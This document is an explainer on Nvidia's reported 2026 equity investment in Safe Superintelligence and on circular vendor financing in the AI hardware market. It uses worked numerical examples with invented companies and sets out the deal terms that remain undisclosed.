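# Nvidia's stake in Safe Superintelligence and its 2026 investments in its own customers

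## Nvidia, its customers and the meaning of circular financing

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips and computer systems that most large AI models run on. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the first nine months of its 2027 financial year. Many of the companies it funds buy its systems or rent them from other companies that have bought them. Critics call this circular financing, meaning that a supplier funds a customer, which then spends money on the supplier's products.

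Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is an AI lab with no product. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it with two colleagues in 2024. On 27 July 2026 Nvidia announced an investment in SSI, which press reports put at $5 billion. SSI will use the money to multiply its computing power on Nvidia hardware.

### What Nvidia sells and who pays for it

Nvidia began in 1993 and first became known for its computer graphics chips. These graphics processing units, or GPUs, carry out many simple calculations at the same time, which is also what training a neural network requires. Today the company mostly sells whole systems in which processors, the links between them and Nvidia's software work as one machine. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the 2026 generation, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in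 its first quarter on sale.

Buyers want these machines for compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. A company can buy its own hardware or rent time on someone else's.

The biggest buyers of Nvidia's hardware are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They use some of the hardware themselves, rent out the rest, and can pay for it from their large, profitable businesses. They also partly compete with Nvidia, since several design their own AI chips, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

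Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is buying AI chips and renting them out. Nvidia calls them "AI clouds". They have no search engine or online shop to fund the purchases, so they depend much more on borrowing.

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and SSI, develop the most capable AI models or aim to. A lab can buy Nvidia's hardware or rent it from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. If it rents, the cloud company pays Nvidia, and the lab may never appear among Nvidia's customers even though its demand prompted the order.

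This makes Nvidia's accounts hard for outsiders to interpret. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August, separates direct customers from indirect customers, who buy through the direct ones. Direct customers include cloud companies and labs, but also distributors and the manufacturers that assemble servers. One unnamed direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue in the quarter to July. It could be a hyperscaler or a firm that builds servers for several other companies. Nvidia also attributed $27.0 billion of that quarter's revenue to customers headquartered in Taiwan, but warned that the end customer may be elsewhere.

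Nvidia publishes a rough split by type of customer, and introduced the current version with its first-quarter results in May (Nvidia, 2026). "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, including Meta. A second group combines AI clouds with industrial and enterprise customers. "Edge computing" covers PCs, game consoles, cars and robots. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in August that the second group would make up roughly half of the data centre business. Estrada (2026) presented her remark as a rebuttal to talk of an AI bubble.

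That half includes ordinary companies and government-backed projects as well as neoclouds. It also depends partly on the hyperscalers, since Nvidia lists hyperscalers renting from AI clouds among the reasons the group grew in the second quarter.

### Why labs need outside money

An AI lab has to pay for compute before it has enough income to do so. Training a model can take months, and the model brings in no revenue until it is finished. Serving paying users then takes more compute, and by the time the revenue arrives, the lab is usually paying to train a successor. A lab like SSI, which sells nothing, has to pay for all of its compute with investors' money.

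Kress told investors, as Estrada reported, that venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025. She said roughly 70% of such money goes on compute, which implies about $280 billion of compute spending from venture money in six months. Nvidia receives only part of that, because some is spent on rival chips and cloud companies keep some as margin.

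Young companies can borrow instead of selling shares, but they borrow on poor terms. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, reported that start-ups financing data centres had often paid interest as high as 15%, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6% to 9%. On a $1 billion loan, the difference is $60 million to $90 million a year. Nvidia similarly says in its August filing that labs and AI clouds want a great deal of compute but cannot yet get investment-grade financing, which is credit on the terms lenders give borrowers they consider unlikely to default.

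Nvidia's payment terms don't much help labs without a strong credit rating. Customers generally have to pay shortly after delivery, and the longer terms Nvidia describes, from 90 days up to a year, are for investment-grade buyers. Other labs need cash on hand or a backer with that rating. Nvidia can be that backer, and unlike a bank, it also gains if the lab buys more chips.

### The terms, with an invented chip maker

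Suppose that Halden makes AI chips, Brightwater is a neocloud and Osier is a lab.

An equity stake is part-ownership of a company. In these deals, Nvidia gets its stakes by paying cash for shares. Suppose a company called Halden pays a lab called Osier $2 billion for new shares that amount to a tenth of the lab. Osier owes no interest and never has to repay the money. Halden gains if the lab becomes more valuable and can lose its whole investment if the lab fails.

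Vendor financing is the broader practice in which a seller lends to its buyers, invests in them or guarantees their debts. For example, Halden lends Brightwater $500 million, and Brightwater spends the loan on Halden's chips. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and Kahn notes that many industries use vendor financing to some degree.

Critics use the term "circular financing" for deals in which a supplier funds a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. For example, a chipmaker called Halden might invest $2 billion in Osier, which rents computers from Brightwater, a cloud company that buys Halden's chips to fill the order. Much of this is vendor financing. The word "circular" emphasizes that the money returns to the supplier, either directly or, as in this example, through a cloud company.

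A take-or-pay commitment is a promise to pay for capacity whether or not the buyer uses it. Osier might promise Brightwater $100 million a year for six years for a hall of computers, and owe the full amount even if the machines stand idle. Brightwater can show that contract to a bank and borrow against it. Halden, the chip maker, could also make the promise itself, and would then carry the risk that nobody wants the computers.

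A credit guarantee is a promise to cover another party's payments if that party fails to make them. For example, Osier might lease a data centre for $300 million a year, with Halden promising the landlord that it will pay if Osier does not. Kahn reports that Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared Nvidia's backing of its customers to parents co-signing a mortgage. Goldberg was referring to equity stakes, which reassure lenders less directly, but the comparison fits a guarantee almost literally. Halden pays nothing when it signs, so a total of its spending on shares would not include the guarantee, however large it was.

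Any of these deals can also be judged by whether the seller's investment created an additional sale, meaning one that would not have happened without the investment and that displaces no other sale. Halden's investment created no additional sale if Osier could have raised the $2 billion from someone else and ordered the same chips, or if Halden was short of chips and Osier's order took the place of another buyer's.

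### What "circular" does and does not imply

"Circular" describes the path money takes in a deal, but not whether the deal was honest or profitable. The dot-com boom included both dishonest circular deals and unprofitable ones.

Kahn describes "roundtripping" by Global Crossing, a fibre-optic network company, and others like it. They paid another company for services, and that company agreed to buy equipment of exactly equal value, often at the end of a quarter so that sales would hit a forecast. Global Crossing went bankrupt, and its executives later paid large legal settlements. These deals were a problem because they existed to produce a revenue figure. An investor who takes a stake in a lab that then trains models on real hardware is doing something different, even if both transactions look circular on a diagram.

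Over the same years, the equipment makers Nortel, Lucent and Cisco lent telecom companies money to buy their equipment. The customers installed it, but they installed far more than anyone needed. Many of them failed, leaving the manufacturers with bad debts. So vendor financing can lose a lot of money even when the sales are real.

Circular financing can also work. *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), an explainer from the German broadcaster DW, traces the pattern in AI to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which became a key customer of Microsoft's cloud. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, told DW that such relationships make strategic sense and are not "financial engineering", but that some companies may disappoint.

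Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette*, that when Nvidia supports its buyers financially, outsiders find it harder to judge how much demand there would be without the support. This complaint about circular deals seems right, and it would hold even if every deal were honest and profitable. The way Nvidia reports its customers makes the problem worse. But the complaint leaves open whether the unsupported demand is large or small.

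Nvidia's accounting is under official scrutiny too. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the SEC was investigating it, but the precise focus is unclear, and as Estrada points out, an investigation does not necessarily mean that anyone did anything wrong. It is not evidence that Nvidia's investments in customers broke a rule. Estrada also cites reports that Kress raised concerns inside the company last spring about guarantees on loans to start-ups buying Nvidia's chips, asking how Nvidia chose the borrowers and how it valued the guarantees. (Kress served briefly as interim chief executive in November, until the board reinstated Jensen Huang on the 23rd.)

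### Stakes in suppliers

Nvidia also holds stakes in some of its suppliers, such as Corning, which makes glass and optical fibre. In the quarter to April, Nvidia announced multi-year agreements with Corning and two other optics companies, Coherent and Lumentum, whose technology moves data between machines as light.

The criticism does not apply to these stakes, because Nvidia is the customer. When Nvidia invests in a supplier and then buys its components, it records the purchases as costs, so they cannot make demand for Nvidia's chips look stronger than it is. Separate objections are that such an investment might be a poor one or might leave competitors short of parts.

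Some holdings are hard to classify. In 2025 Nvidia paid $5 billion for about 4% of Intel, whose chips, as Kahn explains, mostly complement Nvidia's but sometimes compete with them. Nvidia reports its purchases of shares on a single line of its cash-flow statement, $42.4 billion in the first half of the year, and doesn't separate customers from suppliers and other companies. Nvidia therefore spent less than the nine-month total of $58.1 billion on shares in its customers, but how much less is unknown.

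### Nvidia's calendar and revenue

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026, according to Nvidia's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). Fiscal 2027 runs from the next day to 31 January 2027, so it nearly matches calendar year 2026.

| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Last day | Total revenue | Hyperscale | AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | Edge computing |
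|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 April 2026 | $81.6bn | $43.1bn | $32.2bn | $6.4bn |
| Second | 26 July 2026 | $96.2bn | $48.7bn | $40.3bn | $7.2bn |
| Third | 25 October 2026 | $115.8bn | $60.1bn | $47.5bn | $8.2bn |

The totals come from Nvidia's results announcements, the latest of which covered the third quarter and was published on 17 November. The third-quarter split comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the accompanying filing. The earlier splits come from the August 10-Q. Rounding accounts for the small mismatch in the first row.

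Revenue for the three quarters totals $293.6 billion, 36% more than the $215.9 billion Nvidia (2026) reported for all of fiscal 2026. The company forecasts about $130 billion for the fourth quarter, which would be 12% more than in the third. Because the fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, revenue per week would grow by only about 4%.

Nvidia's third-quarter revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a day, so the $5 billion reported for the SSI stake equals roughly four days of revenue. Nvidia announced the investment on 27 July, the first day of that quarter. The balance sheet in its August filing shows the company's position on 26 July, the day before the announcement.

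## What Nvidia and Safe Superintelligence agreed in July 2026

Nvidia's reported $5 billion investment would be the largest SSI has received. SSI's two earlier reported funding rounds raised about $3 billion in total. Public information about the July deal comes from a short joint announcement, a few posts by SSI and its founders, and press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

### SSI's plan and its people

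Ilya Sutskever became known in 2012 for building AlexNet with two other researchers. The image-recognition network helped start the current wave of AI. He left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after backing a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. In June, he announced SSI with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024).

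The founders promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", in a statement quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia, Alphabet Reportedly Back Ex-OpenAI Exec Ilya Sutskever’s AI Startup*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. SSI would sell no chatbot or other product before then, which the founders argued would protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure. In remarks quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said that by "safe" he meant something closer to the safety of a nuclear plant than to the moderation of offensive posts.

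Sutskever loosened the plan a little in November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch. He also argued that the age of scaling was ending, meaning that larger models and more data would no longer be enough without new scientific ideas. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* compares that remark with SSI's decision, eight months later, to commit to a huge expansion of compute. The two positions are compatible, because SSI now believes it has a new idea and wants the compute to try it at scale, though outsiders have no way to check the idea.

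Gross was SSI's first chief executive. He left for Meta in June 2025, after Meta reportedly tried and failed to buy SSI. Sutskever then became chief executive and Levy president.

SSI has few employees for a company with this much money. It had ten in September 2024, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the number at more than 50 in August 2026, split between Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. For 50 employees, $5 billion is $100 million each, so most of it is unlikely to go to salaries.

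### Earlier funding, including Nvidia's first investment

| Reported date | Amount | Valuation | Reported investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1bn | $5bn | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel, NFDG |
| April 2025 | $2bn | $32bn | Greenoaks (lead investor), with Alphabet and Nvidia also reported as backers |
| July 2026 | $5bn | Undisclosed | Nvidia |

SSI itself named its first investors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm*. One was NFDG, an investment firm that Gross helped run. Press reports put SSI's valuation at $5 billion. By the following April, the reported valuation was more than six times as high, and SSI had still released nothing.

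Nvidia's first reported investment in SSI dates from that month. In *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, Reuters relied on one person familiar with the matter and could not establish how much either company had invested. All three companies declined to comment. The $32 billion valuation came from the round led by Greenoaks, so it is a reasonable guide to the price Nvidia paid, but Reuters did not report Nvidia's terms. Alphabet's cloud business had announced a deal that week to sell SSI access to its TPUs, which SSI was then using for most of its research.

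In July 2026, neither company mentioned Nvidia's earlier stake. Their announcement lists Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, Greenoaks and Sequoia among SSI's investors, but not Nvidia or Alphabet. It uses the word "include", so the list may be incomplete and the omission is weak evidence against the Reuters report. The omission does leave the size of Nvidia's total holding unclear, because nobody has quantified its first purchase.

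Published totals for SSI's fundraising conflict, mostly because they cover different periods:

- About $3 billion is the total before July 2026 in Sina Finance's *NVIDIA promises to invest $5 billion in a company* (2026). It matches the rounds of 2024 and 2025 added together.
- About $8 billion is FutureSearch's total, which adds the reported $5 billion from Nvidia to those two rounds.
- About $7 billion comes from PitchBook, a database of private investments, and appears in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It looks like an estimate that includes part of the July money, but a Chinese report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), describes it as the total before Nvidia's deal. Calcalist also treats $7 billion as money SSI had raised previously.

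If the PitchBook figure is right, SSI had raised about $4 billion outside its reported rounds, and its total is now about $12 billion. This is possible because private companies can raise money without announcing it, and SSI never formally announced its 2025 round. PitchBook could also be wrong. FutureSearch found company profiles with totals from $3 billion to $14.1 billion, and considers the highest fabricated. A total of about $8 billion is better supported because all of it comes from reported rounds, but it may be too low.

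### The terms the companies announced

On 27 July, Nvidia and SSI jointly announced a "long-term partnership" and said that Nvidia had also invested in SSI (Nvidia, 2026). They called the investment "substantial" but did not publish the amount, share price or percentage stake.

SSI also gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. The companies said that this and the investment would let SSI increase its compute "by an order of magnitude", or about ten times. They did not say how many systems SSI would get or when. FutureSearch calls this "priority access", which would put SSI ahead of other buyers, but the companies said only "access". The difference could matter a great deal if Vera Rubin systems are scarce.

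SSI was more specific in its own post on X, writing that Nvidia's investment "will let us 10x our compute in the next 12 months", which sets a target of late July 2027. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) also quotes Levy, who said "The computer just got bigger" after attributing progress in deep learning to small, highly skilled teams with big computers.

SSI has never disclosed how much compute it started with, so outsiders can't convert "tenfold" into a number of machines. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI's computers will draw 0.29 gigawatts of electrical power in 2028, which would place SSI second among six new labs founded by well-known researchers. Most of that estimate rests on the Nvidia deal itself, so it can't serve as a check on SSI's claim. The claim also isn't a binding promise, because the announcement carries the usual legal notice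 that expectations about the partnership may not come true.

Under the third term, the two companies will collaborate on Nvidia's "current and future compute platforms", drawing on what they called SSI's insights into the future of AI. In this part of the deal, SSI mainly helps Nvidia. If SSI knows what kind of calculation its next models will need, it could, for instance, tell Nvidia how much memory or what kind of connections to plan for. That example is a guess, since the companies named no project. They also did not say whether Nvidia would pay for the advice.

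Nvidia also said that it entered the partnership after "obtaining rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. This is the only public sign that anyone at Nvidia examined the research before investing. The companies did not describe what Nvidia's staff saw, how long they had access or whether they will see more. SiliconANGLE wrote that Nvidia had credited SSI with significant research milestones, but the announcement mentions none. It refers to a "new research direction" towards powerful and "robustly aligned" AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

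### Where the $5 billion figure comes from

Bloomberg published the amount first. *Nvidia backs Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence with chips and money* (Hemmadi, 2026) attributes it to Bloomberg's unnamed sources and notes that the companies disclosed neither the amount of capital nor the number of chips. Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters on the same day, got the figure from one person briefed on the deal, who described it as an equity investment. Two people told her the companies had put the deal together within weeks.

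The $5 billion figure is fairly solid because two news agencies reported it from their own sources, though both could have spoken to the same person. Verdict asked Nvidia and SSI for comment and printed no reply from either. Headlines that state the figure as fact go slightly beyond the evidence, and the same caution applies to any calculation that uses it.

Nvidia's shares were down 4.5% by late morning that day, but the fall doesn't help in judging the investment. Reports that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre project, covered in Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026), came out the same day.

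### What remains undisclosed

The most basic missing number is SSI's 2026 valuation, which determines how much of the company $5 billion would buy. If investors valued SSI at $32 billion before the new money came in, Nvidia's $5 billion would buy 5/37 of the company, or about 13.5%. At $100 billion, it would buy 5/105, or just under 5%. Whatever stake Nvidia bought in 2025 would be in addition to this. Some reports in July repeated the $32 billion valuation alongside the new investment, which may suggest that Nvidia invested at that valuation, but the figure was already more than a year old.

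It is also unclear whether Nvidia has paid the whole sum. Nvidia "made" an investment according to the joint announcement, "is making" one according to SSI, and "will make" one according to Seetharaman. These could be different ways of describing a signed deal, or Nvidia could be paying in instalments, perhaps with conditions such as SSI taking delivery of a certain amount of hardware.

In a note in its August 10-Q, Nvidia (2026) reported that on 26 July it had $25 billion of commitments to invest in AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, "subject to certain contingencies". It expected to pay $18 billion of this by the end of January 2027 and the rest over the following three financial years. The note names no recipients. The $25 billion could include SSI's money if the companies signed before the announcement, but not if they signed on 27 July.

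The companies have not said whether SSI will buy its Vera Rubin systems or rent them. Sutskever spoke of "having access to a big NVIDIA computer", which fits either arrangement. Renting seems more likely for a lab of about 50 people, because an owner also needs a building, electricity and staff to run the machines. But SSI could own the hardware and pay another company to house it. The arrangement would determine who appears in Nvidia's accounts as the customer.

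The companies have not published any requirement that SSI spend the money on Nvidia hardware. Sutskever called the deal "our big bet on the Vera Rubin platform", and SSI tied the investment to its growth in compute, so it clearly intends to use a lot of Nvidia's systems. Globes wrote that SSI would probably repay the investment by buying graphics processors, but that is an inference from the companies' interests. Without a contract to buy from Nvidia, SSI could spend some of the $5 billion on salaries or on Google's TPUs. The companies have also not disclosed whether Nvidia gets a seat on SSI's board or whether SSI has agreed to limit its use of rival chips.

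### News since the announcement

Nvidia's later financial reports do not provide these missing details. The August 10-Q covers a period that ended the day before the deal. The November results cover the quarter that includes the deal, but their figures combine many investments. In its commentary for that quarter, Nvidia described its equity investments as focused on "frontier labs, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies", Osmonbekov reported.

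Nvidia's share purchases between 27 July and 25 October came to about $15.7 billion, calculated by subtracting the first-half total from the nine-month total. A full payment of $5 billion to SSI would be nearly a third of that, but the purchases could equally include only a first instalment or nothing for SSI.

Nvidia's balance sheet doesn't show the SSI stake separately either, because it combines the company's shares in private companies into one total, which was $47.9 billion on 26 July. Nvidia generally records each holding at the price it paid, then adjusts the value if a comparable transaction shows a different price or if the holding loses value. A new SSI funding round could therefore change the value Nvidia assigns to its stake, but readers of the accounts would see only the effect on the total.

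Vera Rubin systems are now reaching cloud companies that could host SSI. In November, secwatch.observer listed CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius among those receiving them. Google Cloud already supplied SSI with TPUs, so SSI could in principle move to Nvidia's hardware without changing its cloud company. By early December, neither a supplier for the expansion nor a new funding round had been made public.

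In late August, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said that the lab was about to launch its first model. Globes reported that the launch might be days away and that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress. It also said unnamed experts had speculated that the model could keep learning after its initial training by updating its own internal settings as it read. SSI did not comment, and no launch followed.

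In August, FutureSearch gave SSI a 38% chance of releasing or announcing anything publicly in 2026, but by October it had cut that to 8%. In November, FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) reported that SSI had still published no papers or models, about 29 months after its founding. It also cited Sutskever's estimate that AI able to learn as people do, and then surpass them, is 5 to 20 years away. On that timetable, SSI may need several more rounds of investment before it can sell its one product.

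Jensen Huang, who praised Sutskever's work in the July announcement, resigned in the week before Nvidia's quarterly results and was briefly out of office in November, according to *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* (Revell, 2026). Neither company has announced any change to the SSI deal.

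## How money invested in a customer can return as chip sales

When Nvidia pays cash for shares in a lab, some of that cash can return to Nvidia as payment for hardware. The amount depends on what else the lab buys, whether it owns or rents its machines, and how much of each payment other companies keep. Judging whether Nvidia gains from the returning money also requires estimating what it would have sold without investing.

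### The path of the money

Nvidia first pays cash for shares in the lab. All of that money goes to the lab if it issues new shares, but none does if Nvidia buys existing shares from an employee or early backer. SSI plans to spend Nvidia's money on compute, so it presumably issued new shares. The investment itself involves no chip sale.

The lab then spends some of the money on staff, offices, data and taxes, and may keep some in the bank for a year or more. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress estimated that AI companies spend roughly 70% of their venture funding on compute. That figure is an average over very different companies, and SSI probably spends a larger share because its staff is small.

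Compute spending doesn't all go towards Nvidia's products either, and whatever SSI spends on TPUs goes to Google.

A lab that buys its own Nvidia machines needs a building, a power connection, cooling and staff to run them. It may also buy its servers from a manufacturer that assembles them around Nvidia's chips and keeps a margin. A lab that rents machines from a cloud provider pays for all of this through its rent. The provider uses the rent to cover electricity, the building, staff and interest on its loans, and keeps some as profit. The rest pays for hardware, some of which comes from companies other than Nvidia.

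Renting also changes when Nvidia gets its money. If the provider already has suitable idle machines, the lab can rent them without anyone placing a new order. Nvidia sold those machines earlier, so it earns nothing from the lab's rent until the provider buys more machines or replaces the old ones. If the provider pays for new machines out of its rental income over several years, the return to Nvidia can also be gradual.

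Idle machines seem to be rare at the moment. Kress told investors on the August call that Nvidia's compute was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". If so, a new renter either needs new machines or displaces another renter, who then has to look elsewhere, so new rental demand should lead to new orders fairly quickly, as long as Nvidia can fill them.

Renting can even bring Nvidia more money than it invested, and sooner. In another example with the same invented companies, Halden, the chip maker, invests $2 billion in Osier, the lab. Osier signs a five-year contract to rent machines from Brightwater, the neocloud, for $1 billion a year. Brightwater borrows against the contract and spends $3 billion on Halden's machines before Osier starts using them or paying rent. Halden has then made $3 billion of sales after investing $2 billion.

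But Osier has enough money for only two of the five years. If it can't raise more, Brightwater is left with the machines and the loan. Halden will already have received its $3 billion, although its shares in Osier may be worth little by then. Brightwater and its lenders carry much of the risk, unless Halden has guaranteed Osier's payments.

Nvidia pays some of the money it receives to its suppliers, such as memory chip makers. It keeps the rest and still owns the shares. Under some of its agreements with neoclouds, Nvidia can also collect a share of the rental revenue, which Kress described as getting "paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

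### A worked example with the reported $5 billion

The following figures are illustrations, because SSI has not published a budget.

Suppose first that SSI spends all $5 billion on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, was 75% in the quarter to July. At that margin, the hardware would cost Nvidia $1.25 billion to make. The $5 billion Nvidia received for it would offset the $5 billion it paid for the shares. If these were sales Nvidia would not otherwise have made, its net cash cost for the stake would be $1.25 billion, before tax and overheads.

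In effect, Nvidia would have traded machines that cost $1.25 billion to make for $5 billion of shares. An investor with no chips to sell would have to pay the full $5 billion for the same stake.

If Nvidia would have sold the same chips to someone else, the stake costs it the full $5 billion, because it would have earned the $3.75 billion of gross profit without investing.

The calculation fits in one line:

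net cash cost = I − (a × m × R)

Here I is the investment, R is the revenue that reaches Nvidia from the lab's spending, m is the gross margin, and a is the fraction of that revenue from additional sales. If I and R are each $5 billion and m is 0.75, the cost is $1.25 billion when a is 1 and $5 billion when a is 0.

A less generous case uses Kress's 70%, so SSI would spend $3.5 billion of the $5 billion on compute. It also assumes, without a published figure to support it, that 60% of this spending reaches Nvidia and the rest goes on power, buildings, the provider's margin and other companies' equipment. Nvidia would then receive $2.1 billion of revenue and make about $1.6 billion of gross profit. Its net cash cost would be about $3.4 billion if all the sales were additional, and about $4.2 billion if half of them were.

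| Illustrative case | Revenue reaching Nvidia | Net cost if all sales are additional | Net cost if none are |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI spends everything on Nvidia hardware | $5.0bn | $1.25bn | $5bn |
| 70% goes on compute, and 60% of that reaches Nvidia | $2.1bn | $3.4bn | $5bn |
| 95% goes on compute, and 60% of that reaches Nvidia | $2.85bn | $2.9bn | $5bn |
| SSI rents on Osier's terms, and the provider borrows to buy | $7.5bn | gain of $0.6bn | $5bn |

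The last row scales up the Osier example, in which each $2 billion invested led to $3 billion of chip sales. Nvidia would get back slightly more in gross profit than it paid, and would still own the stake. It needs about $6.7 billion of additional sales to recover its investment this way. SSI could not generate that much by spending Nvidia's $5 billion on hardware outright, but it could if it also attracted money from a provider's lenders or from new investors. Those lenders or investors would be relying partly on Nvidia's money in deciding to join.

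Where the sales are additional, tax on the profit from them raises all of these costs. At the 16.5% rate Nvidia reported for the first half of the year, the tax on $3.75 billion of gross profit would be about $0.6 billion, so the stake in the first case would cost nearly $1.9 billion. In the rental case, tax would turn the gain into a cost of about $0.3 billion.

The assumed 75% margin still fitted in the autumn, when Nvidia reported 74.8% for the quarter to October. But in August Kress forecast 71% to 72% for the following quarter and 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028, mainly because memory has become so expensive. SSI plans to expand over the 12 months to July 2027, so much of its hardware could arrive in that period. At margins of 71% to 73%, Nvidia would spend $1.35 billion to $1.45 billion making $5 billion of hardware. These margins are averages for the whole company, and Nvidia does not publish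 one for Vera Rubin alone.

### How much computing $5 billion buys

AI companies often measure large amounts of compute by the electrical power it draws. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Kress said in August that Nvidia's revenue opportunity per gigawatt had risen from about $18 billion with Hopper, its chip generation of the early 2020s, to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with the generation after that, Vera Rubin.

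At $40 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion buys at most about 0.125 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems, with nothing left for a building or electricity. In the 70% case, the $2.1 billion that reaches Nvidia buys about 0.05 gigawatts. The $40 billion covers a full set of Nvidia's products, including its processors and the networks between them, so a customer that used another company's networking equipment would pay Nvidia less per gigawatt.

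About 44,000 GPUs might run on 0.125 gigawatts, based on Kress's estimate that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs in each hardware generation. The conversion is rough because the Ohio site will open later, probably with newer machines.

FutureSearch's median forecast of 0.29 gigawatts for SSI in 2028 would require about $11.6 billion of hardware at the same price, if SSI used only Nvidia's. Nvidia's $5 billion and the roughly $3 billion from SSI's earlier rounds would not be enough to buy it, even if SSI had spent none of that money. SSI could perhaps rent the hardware, which would avoid paying for the machines up front. To reach 0.29 gigawatts, SSI would therefore in practice have to rent, borrow or raise more money.

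### What would have happened without the investment

An investment in a customer returns as chip sales if the customer buys more from Nvidia than it would have without the investment. This is a better test than tracing whether Nvidia's own money came back, because SSI already had money from other investors, and a dollar from Nvidia is no different from a dollar from Sequoia. SSI could pay its staff with Nvidia's money and buy Nvidia's hardware with everyone else's, or do the reverse, and the result would be the same.

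The customer might have bought Nvidia's hardware anyway, with its own money or another investor's. In that case, Nvidia has bought shares at full price, and the investment is good only if the shares do well or the relationship helps Nvidia in some other way. This is most likely with popular labs, because they have the most investors to choose from.

Even here, the investment could indirectly lead to chip sales. If Nvidia takes the place of a venture fund in SSI's round, the fund still has $5 billion to invest. It may put the money into another AI company, which then buys compute. In that case, some of Nvidia's investment would return as sales to a company in which it holds no shares. Nobody outside the fund could trace this effect, and it would not occur if the fund invested outside AI.

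Without Nvidia's investment, the customer might have bought a rival's chips. This is a realistic possibility for SSI, which uses Google's TPUs. Nvidia would then be taking a sale from Google. That would add to Nvidia's total sales if it has chips to spare, but it wouldn't raise total demand for AI hardware. Critics who worry that circular financing makes the AI boom look bigger than it is therefore have less reason to worry about this case. Google and other rivals have more reason to object, since Nvidia would be using its cash to win business that its products might not have won alone.

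If nobody else would fund a customer, it would have bought no chips without Nvidia's investment, so the investment creates new demand. Critics of circular financing usually have this case in mind, because Nvidia's revenue from the customer then lasts only as long as Nvidia keeps investing.

Many deals probably fall between these cases. Without Nvidia, SSI might have raised $2 billion instead of $5 billion and bought less hardware, or it might have raised the same amount a year later. If SSI would have raised the same amount a year later, Nvidia's investment only makes the sale happen a year earlier. Nvidia's revenue then rises sooner and grows more slowly afterward, but the total is the same.

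If Nvidia is short of chips, as Kress said it was in August, filling SSI's order only delays another customer's order. The net cost of the stake then rises back towards $5 billion, whatever SSI would have done without the money. Nvidia would be worse off still if the delay led that other customer to buy less later.

Two common claims about these investments, that they give Nvidia cheap stakes and that they have no effect on demand for its chips, are inconsistent. If the investments lead to sales that would not otherwise have happened, Nvidia acquires its stakes cheaply, but some of its revenue exists only because Nvidia paid for it. If the sales would have happened anyway, the revenue does not depend on the investments, but Nvidia pays full price for the shares. A defender of the deals therefore can't make both claims, and a critic can't say of the same sale that Nvidia bought the demand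 and that it got nothing for its money.

The possible discount also affects how much Nvidia should be willing to pay for the shares. If all $5 billion came back as additional sales, Nvidia would break even, before tax, with shares worth $1.25 billion. In the 70% case, the shares would have to be worth about $3.4 billion. An ordinary investor needs them to be worth the full $5 billion. Nvidia can therefore afford to overpay for shares in a customer. Overpaying could produce misleading revenue figures, and the accounting rules contain a safeguard against this.

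### When Nvidia can record revenue

Under US accounting rules, a seller records revenue when the customer gains control of the goods, regardless of when the customer pays. For hardware, this is usually around the time of delivery. Nvidia reported in its August 10-Q that customers had paid it $15.6 billion in advance during the first half of the year. It treats advances as a liability until it supplies the goods. Customers also owed it $63.1 billion on 26 July for sales it had already recorded.

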